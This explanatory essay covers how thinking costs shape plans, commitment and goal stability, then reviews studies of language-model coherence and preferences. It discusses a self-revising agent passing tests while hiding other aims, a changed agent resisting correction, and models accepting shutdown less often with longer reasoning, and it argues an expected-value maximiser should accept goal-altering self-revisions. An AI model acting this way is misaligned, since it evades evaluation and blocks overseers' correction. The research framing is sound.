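The researcher first states what problem some part of the mind has to solve and how to score a solution. They then list the mental operations people could use, such as recalling a price or comparing two prices, and give each a cost. Next, they work out which strategy scores best after subtracting its costs, and compare it with what people do. If the two differ, the researcher revises the assumptions and tries again, or stops if the assumptions already seem realistic enough.

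With the notation simplified, the best strategy is

$$h^* = \operatorname{argmax}_{h \in H_B} \left( \mathbb{E}[u(\text{result}) \mid h] - \mathbb{E}[\text{cost} \mid h] \right)$$

H<sub>B</sub> contains every strategy h that the brain B can carry out, u is the person's utility, and the cost is whatever else they could have gained with the same time and attention. This extends the value of computation from single thoughts to whole strategies.

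Suppose someone is choosing among twenty phone plans. Reading about all of them takes an hour and saves £50 on average, while reading about five takes a quarter of an hour and saves £40. If an hour is worth £20 to this person, reading about five is better, with a net gain of £35 rather than £30. If an hour is worth £5, reading about all twenty is better, with a net gain of £45 rather than £38.75. The person wants to save money in both cases, and only the amount of reading changes.

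Suppose an office manager, whose time is worth £5 an hour, is choosing a plan for the firm and values each pound the firm saves at 25p. Reading about five plans is worth £8.75 to the manager and reading about all twenty is worth £7.50, so the manager also stops after five. Someone who saw only how much people read couldn't tell whether thinking was expensive for them or they didn't care much about saving. Taylor found a similar ambiguity between beliefs and values.

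The researcher therefore has to assume a utility function, and Lieder and Griffiths agree with two of their critics that the method needs a principled theory of which one to assume. When a model fails, the researcher may revise the assumed goal as well as the assumed costs. Some apparent biases have turned out to be sensible behaviour by people whose goals differed from those the experimenter intended. But revising the assumed goal corrects the researcher's guess and doesn't show that anyone's goal has changed.

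According to *The Design and Composition of Structural Causal Decision Processes* (2026), resource-rational analysis includes the cost of cognitive resources in the agent's utility function. Taken literally, this gives every thinker an extra final goal of avoiding mental effort. Lieder and Griffiths don't need this extra goal because they trace the cost to goals the person already has. Time spent on one decision is no longer available for later ones.

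### How far people look ahead

To observe planning, which is normally hidden, psychologists have had people steer a cartoon spider across a web where each spot hides a gain or a loss. Players can click on a spot to see what is there, but each click makes them wait three seconds. They can stop looking and start moving whenever they like. In one experiment, 95 players earned about 0.9 points less per round than the best strategy would have earned with the same number of clicks, and about 4.9 points more than random clicking.

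The players also adapted to the web. When the largest gains and losses lay at the ends of the paths, players who could click anywhere tended to look there first. When the values were spread evenly, they preferred to start near the spider, although the best strategy didn't require this. The experimenters decided what every spot was worth, so the cost of looking could affect only where people looked and when they stopped.

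People also seem to plan less often when each plan takes more computation. *Prospective Optimization with Limited Resources* describes a task in which each step offers two ways forward. Looking d steps ahead means adding up 2<sup>d</sup> paths of d steps each, so looking five steps ahead takes 160 additions and looking six takes 384. A person who looks six steps ahead instead of five has to replan a little less than half as often to keep the total work the same. People's behaviour showed roughly this trade-off, as if they had a fixed amount of computation available per step.

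### Leaving things out

Another way to save thought is to plan with a simplified picture of the task. Ho, Abel and colleagues (2021), in *People construct simplified mental representations to plan*, tested this with mazes. They score a simplified picture c by

$$\text{VOR}(c) = U(\pi_c) - |c|$$

where π<sub>c</sub> is the plan that someone would make using the picture, U is how well that plan works in the real maze, and |c| is the number of obstacles in the picture. Suppose that keeping an obstacle in mind is as costly as taking one extra step. If forgetting it would lead to a four-step detour, it is worth remembering. An obstacle that no sensible route goes near isn't.

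In the first experiment, 161 people each solved twelve mazes with seven obstacles per maze, then rated how aware they had been of each obstacle. They were more aware of the obstacles that the model included. Because people might just notice whatever lies near their route, Ho and colleagues made new mazes in which some important obstacles were far from the best route. They then showed 78 people pairs of obstacles and asked which one had been in the maze. The model predicted both how often people were right and how confident they were. It also improved the fit more than any of ten rival predictors, which included visual cues and other ways of searching.

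Ho and colleagues don't explain how people find a good simplification. Their model also keeps the goal fixed by design, because the simplified task has the same utility function as the real one. In the model, a person in the maze can forget a wall but not their destination.

### Subgoals

Planning costs can also lead people to set intermediate goals. Correa, Ho and colleagues (2023), in *Humans decompose tasks by trading off utility and computational cost*, give the example of someone who wants to walk from work to the post office and plans a route through a familiar café. Suppose the post office is ten steps away and every junction offers two ways forward. The walker would have about a thousand routes to check. If the café is halfway, planning through it reduces that to 64, with 32 routes to the café and 32 from there to the post office.

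Correa and colleagues score a subgoal z, starting from a place s, by

$$R(s,z) = \mathbb{E}\left[-\text{steps} - t\right]$$

where t is the time that planning takes. A good subgoal therefore makes planning faster without adding much to the walk. Which subgoals are good depends on how the person searches. For someone who wanders at random, aiming for the café first makes things worse, because they may well reach the post office without passing it.

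To test this, 806 people learned their way around networks of eight places, with thirty different networks in all. After thirty trips with assigned destinations, the participants said which places they would use as subgoals. Among theories of how people ought to divide up a task, one based on planning costs fitted the answers best, but a simpler rule, which favours places on many shortest routes, fitted even better. Correa and colleagues suggest that people use something like this rule as a shortcut to good subgoals.

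The link with what people did was weaker. When several routes were equally short, people took one that passed through their stated subgoal 75.4 per cent of the time, compared with 70.5 per cent expected by chance. The instructions also told them that setting subgoals might help, so the experiment is better evidence about which subgoals people choose than about whether they would set any unprompted.

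A subgoal can point away from the final goal. *A space of goals* gives the example of aiming off, a mountaineering technique. A walker looking for a bridge in fog may head well to the left of it, so that they know to turn right when they reach the river. An observer who saw only the first part of the walk might think the walker had no interest in the bridge, but if the fog lifts, the walker will go straight to it.

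### Running a farm

Real goals often involve many things that affect one another. In *Resource-rational models of human goal pursuit*, Prystawski, Mohnert and colleagues (2020) had people manage a farm on an imaginary planet. Participants had ten rounds to bring five measures close to a target by adjusting inputs such as nutrients and pesticides. Their score was the remaining distance from the target plus a small penalty for the inputs, so lower was better. Of 180 recruits, 111 passed the attention checks and didn't report misunderstanding the task.

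Participants did badly, with a median score of 116.0 compared with 4.7 for the best possible method (lower is better). They typically changed two inputs per round, while the best method changed four. Prystawski and colleagues compared the participants' choices with four models of a player with limited attention, limited foresight or both, and estimated that one of these best described more than 97 per cent of people.

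That figure is less impressive than it sounds, because the only alternatives were the perfect player, one that adjusted inputs fairly haphazardly and one that did nothing. The limited models also wrongly predicted that ten of the thirty starting positions would be easier for people with limited attention and foresight. People did no better on them, with medians of 117.3 and 116.4.

One of the limited models sometimes left every input at zero for all ten rounds, which is the closest any of these models comes to dropping a goal because of the effort of thinking. The simulated farmer still had the same target throughout, but attending to the farm took more effort than the progress was worth. If attention took less effort, it would start farming.

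Prystawski and colleagues also use planning costs to explain why people set goals at all. A perfect decision-maker could just choose the series of actions with the highest expected utility. A person who wants a good life can't work out what that series is, so they first get a drink of water and then think about what to do next. *Toward a normative theory of (self-)management by goal-setting* (2023) also applies the resource-rational formula to setting goals. On this account, thinking costs affect goals in the everyday sense but not final goals, because the drink is a means to the good life.

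### What would show a change of goal

The participants probably didn't want to reach even the farm's target for its own sake. They received a few dollars for taking part and up to a dollar more for a good score. If some had switched to an easier target, they might still have wanted the money just as much.

To show an effect on final goals, a model has to let the final goal vary and needs some other standard for comparing the candidates. In the formula above, u is both the person's goal and the standard, so the best strategy always serves u. Lieder and Griffiths also give a broader definition, which picks out the best whole mind that a brain could support:

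$$m^* = \operatorname{argmax}_{m \in M_B} \mathbb{E}[u(\text{life history}) \mid m]$$

The best mind by this standard might not want what u measures. Working out what it would want is another case of the optimal reward problem, with a brain in place of the simulated bird. Resource-rational analysis could therefore model an effect of thinking costs on final goals, but the experiments above use a narrower kind of model, in which the goal is fixed.

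In a commentary, Szollosi and Newell objected that people can invent their own problems, unlike a cash register, which has a fixed job. Lieder and Griffiths replied that researchers could study how people solve these problems as though evolution had set them. That is a sensible way to study people's methods, but it doesn't explain why someone chose the problem.

Finding that people with demanding goals think more, or that people who dislike thinking have simple goals, wouldn't be enough to show that thinking costs change people's goals, because goals themselves affect how much thinking is worthwhile. Lieder and Griffiths point out that someone who values new knowledge above everything else may be quite rational to spend thousands of hours on astrophysics.

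An experiment would need to make planning harder for some people, keep their information and rewards the same, and later remove the difficulty. Suppose a group of keen gardeners want something in flower every month, which takes a lot of planning. Half of them get software that does the planning. After a few years, many of those without it have settled for one big display in June. Then everyone gets the software. If these gardeners go back to growing flowers all year round, the effort of planning had changed only their plans. If they turn down the year-round garden even though the software would now plan it for them, their final goal may have changed.

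They may also have grown fond of what they were used to. A third group could test this by growing the June display from the start, with the software doing the planning. If this group becomes equally attached to it, familiarity explains the attachment, not the cost of thinking. The experiments above support the claim that thinking costs shape plans, attention and subgoals, but none of them makes a comparison like this, so they leave open whether thinking costs also change final goals.

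### Choosing how to think is also hard

The person with the phone plans knew in advance how much each way of reading would save, which is unrealistic. Without that knowledge, they would have to think about how to choose. *Information-Theoretic Bounded Rationality* (2015) points out that this thinking also has a cost, which leads back to the regress that worried Savage.

*Definition and Complexity of Some Basic Metareasoning Problems* proves that three of these choices are computationally hard. Dividing thinking time among several problems is NP-complete, meaning that it is NP-hard but a proposed answer is easy to check. Dividing it among the options in a single decision is NP-hard. Choosing a limited number of enquiries to identify one's situation is also NP-hard, even in a restricted version. The general version is PSPACE-hard, meaning that it is at least as hard as any problem a computer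 can solve with a polynomial amount of memory and unlimited time.

As with other goals, these results don't show how much an agent loses by settling for a good answer instead of the best one. Suppose someone has an hour for twenty tasks, and each task earns a fixed reward once they have spent a set number of whole minutes on it. This is a small knapsack problem, and a standard method finds the best of the roughly one million possible sets of tasks in about 1,200 steps. With more complicated tasks, the person might do much worse.

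Even when metareasoning is tractable, it can take more time than it is worth. *Metareasoning for Planning Under Uncertainty* (2015) considers agents that try to reach a destination as efficiently as possible when their actions have uncertain results. Deciding when such an agent should keep planning takes polynomial time if its planner runs in polynomial time. The paper still calls optimal metareasoning "utterly impractical" because it takes appreciably more work than the planning itself. The agent would then have to divide its time between planning and thinking about planning, which is another problem of the same kind. It would also need to know in advance how its own planner would behave. The paper therefore uses approximations.

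Correa and colleagues face the same difficulty. Searching through every possible set of subgoals takes more computation than simply solving the task, but it can still be worthwhile if the subgoals are useful many times. If finding a good set takes 1,000 units of computation and saves 20 on every trip, it takes fifty trips to save as much computation as the search used. A person who makes the trip only once would use less computation by skipping the search.

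Lieder and Griffiths accept that choosing the best way to think is even less tractable than choosing the best action, but argue that resource rationality doesn't require people to make that choice. A resource-rational person follows a simple rule for deciding how much to think, and the rule only has to work well on average across the situations they are likely to meet. Such a person will sometimes act too fast or think too long, so a few examples of bad judgement don't refute the theory.

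This is a good answer to the regress, but it makes the theory harder to test. If someone thinks too long about a phone plan, the rule they used may be a poor one, or it may be a good rule that failed in this case. A researcher would need to know what situations the rule was suited to in order to tell which. Lieder and Griffiths say it is too early to know how resource-rational people are, and they present their approach as a way to look for explanations, not as evidence that people think well.

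### Leaving the problem to evolution

Lieder and Griffiths propose that people seldom have to find good rules themselves, because evolution, learning and childhood development have already done most of that work. Rich, Blokpoel and colleagues (2020), in *How Intractability Spans the Cognitive and Evolutionary Levels of Explanation*, object that if finding a good set of rules is intractable for a person, it may be intractable for evolution too.

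To make this exact, they define a search for a mental design C from some class of designs. The search has a list S of situations and a function m that says how good each action is in each situation. It has to find a design for which

$$\frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{s \in S} m(C(s), s) \ge v_{\min} \quad \text{and} \quad \text{cost}(C) \le d_{\max}$$

In words, the design must do well enough on average without using too many resources. Rich and colleagues prove that this problem is NP-hard when the class consists of resource-rational designs. They translate another NP-hard problem into it, in which you have a list of possible teams of three and must decide whether you can pick teams so that everybody is on exactly one. The result can hold even when v<sub>min</sub> is well below the best possible value. They prove the same result for minds made up of simple rules of thumb and for minds made up of many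 specialised modules.

A mind that always maximises expected utility is comparatively easy to design, because a short program can do this in any environment by trying every combination of actions and situations and picking the best. But that program takes far too long to run. So either the mind must do the hard computation each time it decides, or whatever process designed the mind must do it beforehand.

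One reply is that evolution is a random process, not an attempt to solve a problem. Rich and colleagues answer that the same limits apply to what random search can reliably do in polynomial time. A better reply is that evolution didn't have to succeed in every possible environment. Species without an adequate design died out, so the minds we can study come from the cases where the search worked. Rich and colleagues suspect that the world is "friendly" in some way, so that minds and evolution tend to face problems they can solve. They acknowledge that this isn't an explanation until someone shows what makes those problems easy.

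Their comparison also bears on orthogonality, although they don't discuss it. An engineer could replace the goal of a mind that searches through everything and leave the rest of the program alone. The mind would be just as slow as before. But a mind that relies on shortcuts uses ones that evolution or learning found for a particular function m. Many of them may stop working if the goal changes, and finding replacements is intractable in the worst case.

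A person who had spent thirty years learning to run a profitable farm would have this problem if they suddenly wanted only to protect its rarest beetle. They would know the farm well, but their habits about when to mow, what to spray and which reports to ignore would suit the old goal. A limited mind's existing goals therefore have an advantage over new ones, whether or not the existing goals are simpler. Defenders of strong orthogonality can reply that someone else could have spent those thirty years learning to protect the beetle.

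## Does the cost of reconsidering a goal protect it or erode it?

A farmer with thirty years of habits has a good reason not to ask what else the farm could be for. Answering takes time, and a new answer would make many of the habits useless. The time and disruption involved in reconsidering a goal can therefore keep it in place. But if examining its goal takes an agent a lot of time or effort, the agent may also fail to notice when the goal has changed by accident.

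### Intentions as settled questions

The philosopher Michael Bratman developed an influential account of how commitment saves thought. *Intention, Plans, and Practical Reason* (Bratman, 1987) treats intentions as parts of larger, unfinished plans. His later paper, *Planning and the Stability of Intention*, gives the example of someone who intends to fly home on Sunday evening. They no longer have to weigh every possible way of spending Sunday, only work out how to get to the airport. They can also ignore any option that clashes with their other plans, such as an afternoon limousine that leaves while they are meeting a friend. Bratman argues for settling such things in advance because people are "not frictionless deliberators", so they can't do all their thinking at the moment of action, and because they need to coordinate with others and with their own later selves.

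Intentions can't serve this purpose if the person keeps reconsidering them. *Plans and Resource-Bounded Practical Reasoning* (Bratman, Israel and Pollack, 1988) turned the idea into a design for an agent with limited resources. A filter discards options that conflict with the agent's plans, and the agent deliberates only about the rest. An override lets a conflicting option through if it looks important enough.

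Their example is a robot that sets out to mend a computer screen with a new picture tube. If it finds that someone has just turned the contrast down, it should drop its plan. If it finds that the old tube is repairable, the decision is less clear. Suppose replacing the tube takes 20 minutes, repairing it takes 18, and comparing the two options takes 5. A robot that stops to compare them finishes after 23 minutes, so it would have done better to carry on with the slightly slower plan.

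No override can get every case right. If it reopened a question exactly when deliberation would lead to a worthwhile change, the agent could skip the deliberation and just switch. Cariani's *Intention Reconsideration in Artificial Agents* adds that an override is useful only if it takes much less computation than deliberation, so it has to be an imperfect guide to what deliberation would conclude. Making it more sensitive catches more opportunities but wastes more time on fruitless deliberation.

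### Filling holes in a changing world

*Introducing the Tileworld* (Pollack and Ringuette, 1990) described a simulated world for testing such trade-offs. An agent moves around a grid and scores points by filling holes, which appear and disappear while it works. The experimenter controls how fast the world changes and how readily the agent reconsiders.

Kinny and Georgeff (1991), in *Commitment and Effectiveness of Situated Agents*, used a simplified version to compare agents that reconsidered at every clock tick, after a fixed number of ticks, or only after completing their current plan. As Cariani summarises the results, the agents that stuck to their plans did best when the world changed slowly, and the agents that constantly reconsidered did best when it changed very fast.

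Planning time also matters. If making a plan takes four time steps, an agent that plans once reaches a hole ten moves away in 14 steps, while one that replans before every move needs 50. In *Principles of Intention Reconsideration*, Schut and Wooldridge simulated planning times of 0, 1, 2 and 4 steps. When planning took no time, the committed agent did better in slowly changing worlds, but the constant reconsiderer overtook it once the speed of change passed about 28 on a scale from 1 to 80. When planning took four steps, the constant reconsiderer suffered most.

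The computer scientist Martha Pollack, in *Filtering as a Reasoning-Control Strategy*, tested 14 degrees of commitment at 11 speeds of change, with 51 runs for each combination. The most committed agent outscored the least committed one at every speed, and the gap was widest at middle speeds. The difference wasn't statistically significant at the slowest speed, where scores varied too much because an agent could sometimes complete every task, or at the fastest, where both agents failed at nearly everything. Deliberation took time in these runs, which may be why Pollack, unlike Schut and Wooldridge, found no speed at which constant reconsideration did better.

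### Deciding when to think again

An agent can also adjust its commitment as it goes. Schut and Wooldridge treat this as metareasoning, so in principle their agent reconsiders when the expected gain exceeds the cost. Working this out exactly takes too much computation, so in Tileworld the agent uses a rough rule. It reconsiders when

$$d_{\text{target}} > \frac{d_{\text{average}}}{n_{\text{new}}}$$

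where d<sub>target</sub> is the distance to the hole it is heading for, d<sub>average</sub> is its average distance from the squares of the grid, and n<sub>new</sub> is an estimate of how many holes have appeared since it last deliberated. With an average distance of 10 and four new holes, it carries on towards a hole two steps away but reconsiders if the hole is six steps away. When planning took no time, this agent beat both of the fixed ones at every speed. When planning took four steps, it did about as well as the committed agent with far fewer moves.

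Schut and Wooldridge's adaptive agent became less committed as planning became slower, which seems to count against the idea that cost protects commitments. They explain that more changes happen while a slow agent is planning, so it does better to replan sooner. This effect is real, but their Tileworld rule doesn't subtract planning time, so the agent couldn't take that time into account. Cariani makes the related objection that a rule comparing two facts about the grid barely counts as reasoning about reasoning. *Intention Reconsideration as Metareasoning* (van Zee and Icard, 2015) treats the choice to reconsider more directly. At each step, its agent either follows its current policy or computes a new one for the changed world.

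Paglieri, Cupiał and colleagues (2025), in *Learning When to Plan*, trained a language model to play a survival game and subtracted points for the text it wrote while planning. Larger penalties made it plan less, which is the more expected effect of cost, and did little harm to its results.

Paglieri and colleagues also found that planning too often can hurt performance even when the game pauses while the model plans. An untrained model did best when it planned at intermediate intervals. In a search through a partly hidden network, the version that planned before every move retraced its steps most often. They suggest that frequent new plans of uneven quality make an agent's behaviour unstable. Reconsidering a goal may therefore risk errors as well as take time.

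### From intentions to final goals

All these studies concern intentions and subgoals. The Tileworld agent's goal throughout is to score points, and the repair robot's is to have working equipment. Bratman assumes in his examples that the person's relevant intrinsic desires stay the same, and judges habits of reconsidering by how well they satisfy the person's desires in the long run.

An agent has no deeper desire by which to judge a final goal. It can ask only whether reconsidering the goal would serve that same goal, and if the goal is clearly defined, the answer will usually be no, even when thinking takes no time or effort. So Bratman's argument isn't needed to explain why such an agent doesn't reconsider its goal.

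It applies better to people, whose final goals are often vague. Someone who wants a good life might benefit from working out what that means, but that could take years, so they may reasonably leave it alone. Bratman also points out that intentions become harder to reopen as other plans come to depend on them. This can happen to final goals too. A person who has lived for music for thirty years probably has a job and friendships that depend on it, and would have to rethink those as well if they reconsidered the goal.

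### Gandhi without foresight

Gandhi's refusal of the pill that would make him want to kill people depends on his knowing what the pill does, not on the cost of thinking. Suppose instead that the pill makes Gandhi slightly better at preventing wars, and that one pill in a thousand also makes him want to kill, with no warning. Refusing is no longer obviously right, because a single pill might save many lives. The danger grows if he takes one every day.

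If each revision has a chance ε of changing the goal undetected, and the revisions are independent, the goal survives n revisions with probability

$$(1-\varepsilon)^n$$

If ε is 0.1 per cent, the chance of surviving a thousand rounds is 37 per cent, the same as in the example of the agent that retrains its planner every night. The chance is very different at other error rates.

| Chance of undetected change per revision | Survives 100 revisions | Survives 1,000 | Survives 10,000 |
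|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 37% | 0.004% | practically 0 |
| 0.1% | 90% | 37% | 0.005% |
| 0.01% | 99% | 90% | 37% |

These rates are illustrative, but at any constant error rate the chance that the goal survives eventually falls towards zero. A goal has a good chance of lasting indefinitely only if the error rate falls over successive revisions. If the risk is 0.1 per cent at the first revision, a quarter of that at the second, a ninth at the third and so on, the chance of ever losing the goal is below 0.2 per cent.

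This needn't take much extra checking. Suppose the agent has tests that each catch half of the faults that the others miss. Compared with the first revision, it needs about 20 more tests at the thousandth and about 40 more at the millionth to reduce the risk at this pace. But if all the tests miss the same kind of fault, adding more of them won't help.

A shared blind spot can also make a goal more likely to survive. Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance that the agent's checks have a flaw that lets through a change of goal in 1 per cent of revisions, and a 90 per cent chance that they miss nothing. The risk at the first revision is again 0.1 per cent, but the goal now has a 90 per cent chance of surviving a thousand revisions, compared with 37 per cent if the errors were independent. This is much better for a single agent but worse for anyone who relies on backups. If a thousand copies of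 the agent had independent errors, about 370 of them would keep the goal. If they all used the same checks, there would be a 10 per cent chance that almost none of them would keep it.

Errors are less serious if something can correct them later. Suppose that once the goal has changed, each further revision has a 1 per cent chance of restoring it. With the usual 0.1 per cent risk of a change, the agent would have its original goal about 91 per cent of the time in the long run. But the agent is unlikely to correct itself, because, like the farming robot that went on ploughing, it would judge revisions by its new goal and have no reason to restore the old one. The correction would have to come from people, another agent or some part of the system that still has the original goal, and the changed agent might have a reason to prevent it.

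### Checking what a successor wants

Some goals are easier than others to check after a revision. Even if an agent has its goal in writing, its successor may interpret the words differently. To find out, the agent could compare its judgements of various outcomes with its successor's.

If the two agree on about 3,000 randomly chosen outcomes, the agent can be 95 per cent confident that they disagree on fewer than one in a thousand outcomes of that kind. This test takes 50 minutes if judging each outcome takes a second, but more than eight years if it takes a day. Goals that are quick to evaluate are therefore easier to preserve, as well as easier to plan for.

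Separable goals may also have a short test for whether a revision has changed them. Suppose the value of an outcome depends on 20 yes-or-no features. If the goal is a sum of separate parts, one per feature, the values of 21 outcomes determine all the others: the outcome with no features and the 20 outcomes with exactly one. If the features can interact in any way, the agent may have to compare all of the roughly one million combinations. But the short test is enough only if the revision can't have introduced interactions, because the 21 outcomes wouldn't reveal them.

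Goals with rare exceptions are hard to check even when each judgement is quick. If an exception matters in one situation in a million, a random sample of 3,000 has about a 0.3 per cent chance of including such a situation. The successor could have lost the exception and still pass.

By Yudkowsky's own rule, these differences could count against strong orthogonality. An agent paid to achieve the same goal would also have to check its successors, as a defender might reply, but then both agents face a difficulty that the strong thesis leaves out. This difficulty would matter most if there were no easier way to check successors when the goal is slow to judge, which is still an open question.

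### Trusting a more capable mind

Testing also assumes that the successor will keep behaving as it does in the test. *Embedded Agency* points out that a system with other aims has a reason to wait until testing ends before acting on them. The problem gets worse as the agent searches through more possible successors, because a large enough set is likely to include some that exploit weaknesses in the test.

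The old agent also can't work out in advance everything its successor will do. If it could, it would hardly need a more capable successor. It has to trust the successor to use its intelligence for the right goal without predicting its exact actions. Researchers call this Vingean reflection. People do this when they plan a route through an unfamiliar city and leave the details of the driving to their later selves. That is easy to accept because the driver will be the same person with a little more information. A much more intelligent successor may reason in terms the old agent doesn't understand. It may also find the old agent's goal confused, as an adult would find a toddler's wants confused if they tried to help it achieve everything it seems to want.

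Two opposite mistakes make this trust hard to formalise. An agent that trusts its successor because it trusts all its own reasoning runs into Löb's theorem. If it instead trusts its future self for no reason, it can fall into the procrastination paradox, putting off a task forever because each day it assumes it will do the task later. In 2019, *Embedded Agency* reported that the known solutions covered only limited kinds of agents, such as satisficers. The later theorems for agents that maximise expected utility still leave out realistic limits on computation.

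### Can an agent refuse to change?

An agent could avoid all these risks by refusing every revision, but this is much harder if it must keep learning. *Embedded Agency* treats building a successor that shares your goals as essentially the same problem as keeping your own goals stable over time. Years of ordinary learning can produce a mind far more capable than the original, even if the agent never decides to rewrite itself. Even if the agent fixes its goal and lets only its knowledge change, a new understanding of the world may change what the goal refers to.

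An agent that refuses revisions also gives up improvements. Suppose each revision makes an agent 1 per cent better at making paperclips but has a 0.1 per cent chance of changing its goal, after which it makes no paperclips. Each revision then multiplies its expected output by 1.01 × 0.999, or about 1.009. After a thousand revisions, its expected output is about 7,700 times its starting level, although it has only a 37 per cent chance of keeping its original goal.

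An agent that maximises the expected number of paperclips should accept all of these revisions, even though it will probably end up wanting something else. Under the Gandhi argument, it has a reason to protect its goal only because doing so usually leads to more paperclips. When a risky improvement is expected to lead to even more, it should take the risk for the same reason.

The answer can be different for a goal that the agent can satisfy completely. If it wants 32 paperclips and is already 99.99 per cent sure of making them, a revision can add at most 0.01 percentage points to its chance of success, which isn't worth a 0.1 per cent risk of losing the goal. An agent with a modest goal can therefore stop changing without losing much, at least if no rival threatens it. An agent should also be more cautious if its changed self would do active harm by its present standards, as Gandhi's would.

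Better checks would let the ambitious paperclip maker improve with less risk. Cutting the chance of an undetected change in each revision from 0.1 to 0.01 per cent would raise its chance of keeping the goal through a thousand revisions from 37 to 90 per cent. Judged by its present goal, the checks are worth running as long as they use up less than about 9 per cent of the improvement from each revision. If they use up more, the agent can expect to make more paperclips by skipping them and accepting the greater risk of losing the goal.

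## Does longer thinking make an AI system's aims more consistent?

The risk that a revision will change an agent's goal is hard to measure, but language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, offer related evidence. Many write out their reasoning before they answer, and experimenters can vary its length to see whether the models' answers and actions become more consistent.

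### Two kinds of error

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, asked whether models fail because they consistently aim at the wrong thing or because they are erratic. They put each question to the same model at least 30 times and split its average error into two parts:

$$\text{error} = \text{bias}^2 + \text{variance}, \qquad \text{error-incoherence} = \frac{\text{variance}}{\text{error}}$$

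Bias is the distance between the model's average answer and the right one. Variance measures how widely the answers scatter around their average. The table applies the split to a question whose right answer is 10. (For multiple-choice questions, Hägele and colleagues use a version based on the probability of each answer.)

| Answers | Bias² | Variance | Error | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
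| 12 every time | 4 | 0 | 4 | 0% |
| 10 and 14 equally often | 4 | 4 | 8 | 50% |
| 9 and 11 equally often | 0 | 1 | 1 | 100% |

The model in the last row is both the most accurate and the most "incoherent", because the measure describes the kind of errors a model makes, not how many it makes.

Hägele and colleagues tested Anthropic's Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and the Qwen3 family of open models on science and general-knowledge questions, software repairs and questions about AI safety. Errors were more incoherent on questions where models reasoned longer. Those questions were also harder, so the researchers compared longer and shorter attempts at the same question. The longer attempts were about as accurate, but their errors were considerably more incoherent.

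This doesn't show that longer thinking causes incoherence. *Another short critique of the Anthropic hot mess paper* points out that a long chain of plausible reasoning can probably justify more answers than a short one, whichever model produces it. A model that goes wrong early may also write more as it tries to recover. Better evidence about the effect of extra thought comes from tests in which the experimenters increased the reasoning budget. Accuracy improved and error-incoherence fell slightly for every model except Sonnet 4.

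Averaging several answers helped more. Hägele and colleagues combined up to 32 of o4-mini's answers to a question, and the variance fell in inverse proportion to the number combined, while the bias stayed the same. If the model in the middle row of the table averaged four answers, its variance would fall from 4 to 1 and its error-incoherence from 50 to 20 per cent. An agent that acts in the world can't usually do this, because it can't undo its earlier attempts.

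Larger Qwen3 models made fewer errors. Their remaining errors were more consistent on easy questions and tended to be less consistent on the hardest ones, though the trend on the hardest questions was noisy. In a simpler test, Hägele and colleagues trained small networks to imitate a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical surface. As network size increased, bias fell faster than variance, which suggests that the networks learned the correct target before they learned to move towards it reliably. Hägele and colleagues conclude that the failures of advanced AI may look more like industrial accidents than like the steady pursuit of a wrong goal.

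In *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, RobertM objects that coherence stayed the same or rose with model size in most of the experiments, and that a system with tiny errors could count as very incoherent while pursuing a harmful goal very well. The research team replied, conceding that the word "coherence" had caused confusion and suggesting "cross-sample error-consistency" instead. Jascha Sohl-Dickstein, a co-author of the paper, still expects such measured trends to predict the errors of superintelligent systems better than thought experiments do. *The hot mess paper conflates three distinct failure modes* argues that the measure combines failures with different causes.

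RobertM's objection is right about goals. A model that gives the same wrong answer to a chemistry question every time has high bias, but its goals needn't be unusual. High variance doesn't show that a model has no stable goal either, since the model may just be bad at achieving its goal.

### When more reasoning does harm

Gema, Hägele and colleagues (2025), in *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*, looked for tasks that models do worse on when they reason longer. In one question, they told the model that it had an apple and an orange, added irrelevant probabilities, and asked how many fruits it had. Claude Opus 4 was almost always right with little or no reasoning, but its accuracy fell to between 85 and 90 per cent as it reasoned longer. When the question included five distractions, DeepSeek R1 was right about 70 per cent of the time in its shortest answers and 30 per cent in its longest.

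In another task, models predicted students' grades from their habits. As Opus 4 reasoned longer, it relied less on hours of study, the best predictor, and more on sleep and stress. A few examples of real students and their grades largely corrected this. The task stayed the same, so the extra reasoning changed which information the models used, not what they were trying to do.

Gema and colleagues also asked models whether they would accept being switched off. With more reasoning, the acceptance rate fell from 60 to 47 per cent for Sonnet 4, rose from 72 to 76 for OpenAI's o3, and hardly changed for R1. Most of the other safety questions showed no clear trend. If these answers reflect values at all, they fit Taylor's view that thinking changes values without making them converge. But Sonnet 4's longer answers often included doubts about whether its preference was real or simulated, which a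 questionnaire can't resolve.

### Do models' preferences fit a utility function?

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, gave 23 models pairs drawn from 500 outcomes, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the right to own property, and asked which they preferred. They then looked for the utilities that best explained the choices. Each outcome's utility has an average μ and varies from one choice to the next with variance σ², so the chance that the model prefers x to y is

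$$P(x \succ y) = \Phi\!\left(\frac{\mu_x - \mu_y}{\sqrt{\sigma_x^2 + \sigma_y^2}}\right)$$

where Φ gives the probability that a standard bell-curve variable falls below a given number. If the averages differ by 1 and each variance is 0.5, the model should choose the better outcome 84 per cent of the time.

This formula fitted larger models better. In the largest, fewer than 1 per cent of triples formed a cycle, in which the model prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. Random choices would produce cycles in 25 per cent of triples. Larger models also gave lower ratings to futures in which their own preferences had been reversed, which resembles Gandhi's attitude to the pill. However, in open-ended answers, even the largest named the outcome with the highest fitted utility only a little over 60 per cent of the time.

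One weakness of this method is that the models never had to act on their choices. In *AI Revealed Preferences*, Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026) made 20 models, up to OpenAI's GPT-5.4, start on whichever task they chose. Cycles were again rarer in more capable models, though the trend is weaker without the models that tend to pick an option because of its position. Both studies support Taylor's prediction that preferences become more consistent as intelligence increases.

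Models look less consistent on a more demanding test, which checks whether a model that prefers A to B also prefers an improved version of A to B. For *Incoherent Values?*, Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026) wrote seven versions of each of 100 outcomes, from worst to best, and compared every version with 30 other statements. A model passed a comparison if it never became less likely to choose the outcome as the outcome improved. The average pass rate across 16 configurations was 59.5 per cent, although the models picked the better version 97 per cent of the time when they saw two versions of the same outcome side by side.

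Larger models didn't clearly do better, but reasoning usually helped:

| Model | Pass rate without reasoning | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 25.3% | 58.2% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54.1% | 74.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 41.3% | 58.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 80.1% |
| Nemotron 3 Super | 71.9% | 74.0% |
| GLM-4.5 | 79.5% | 70.7% |

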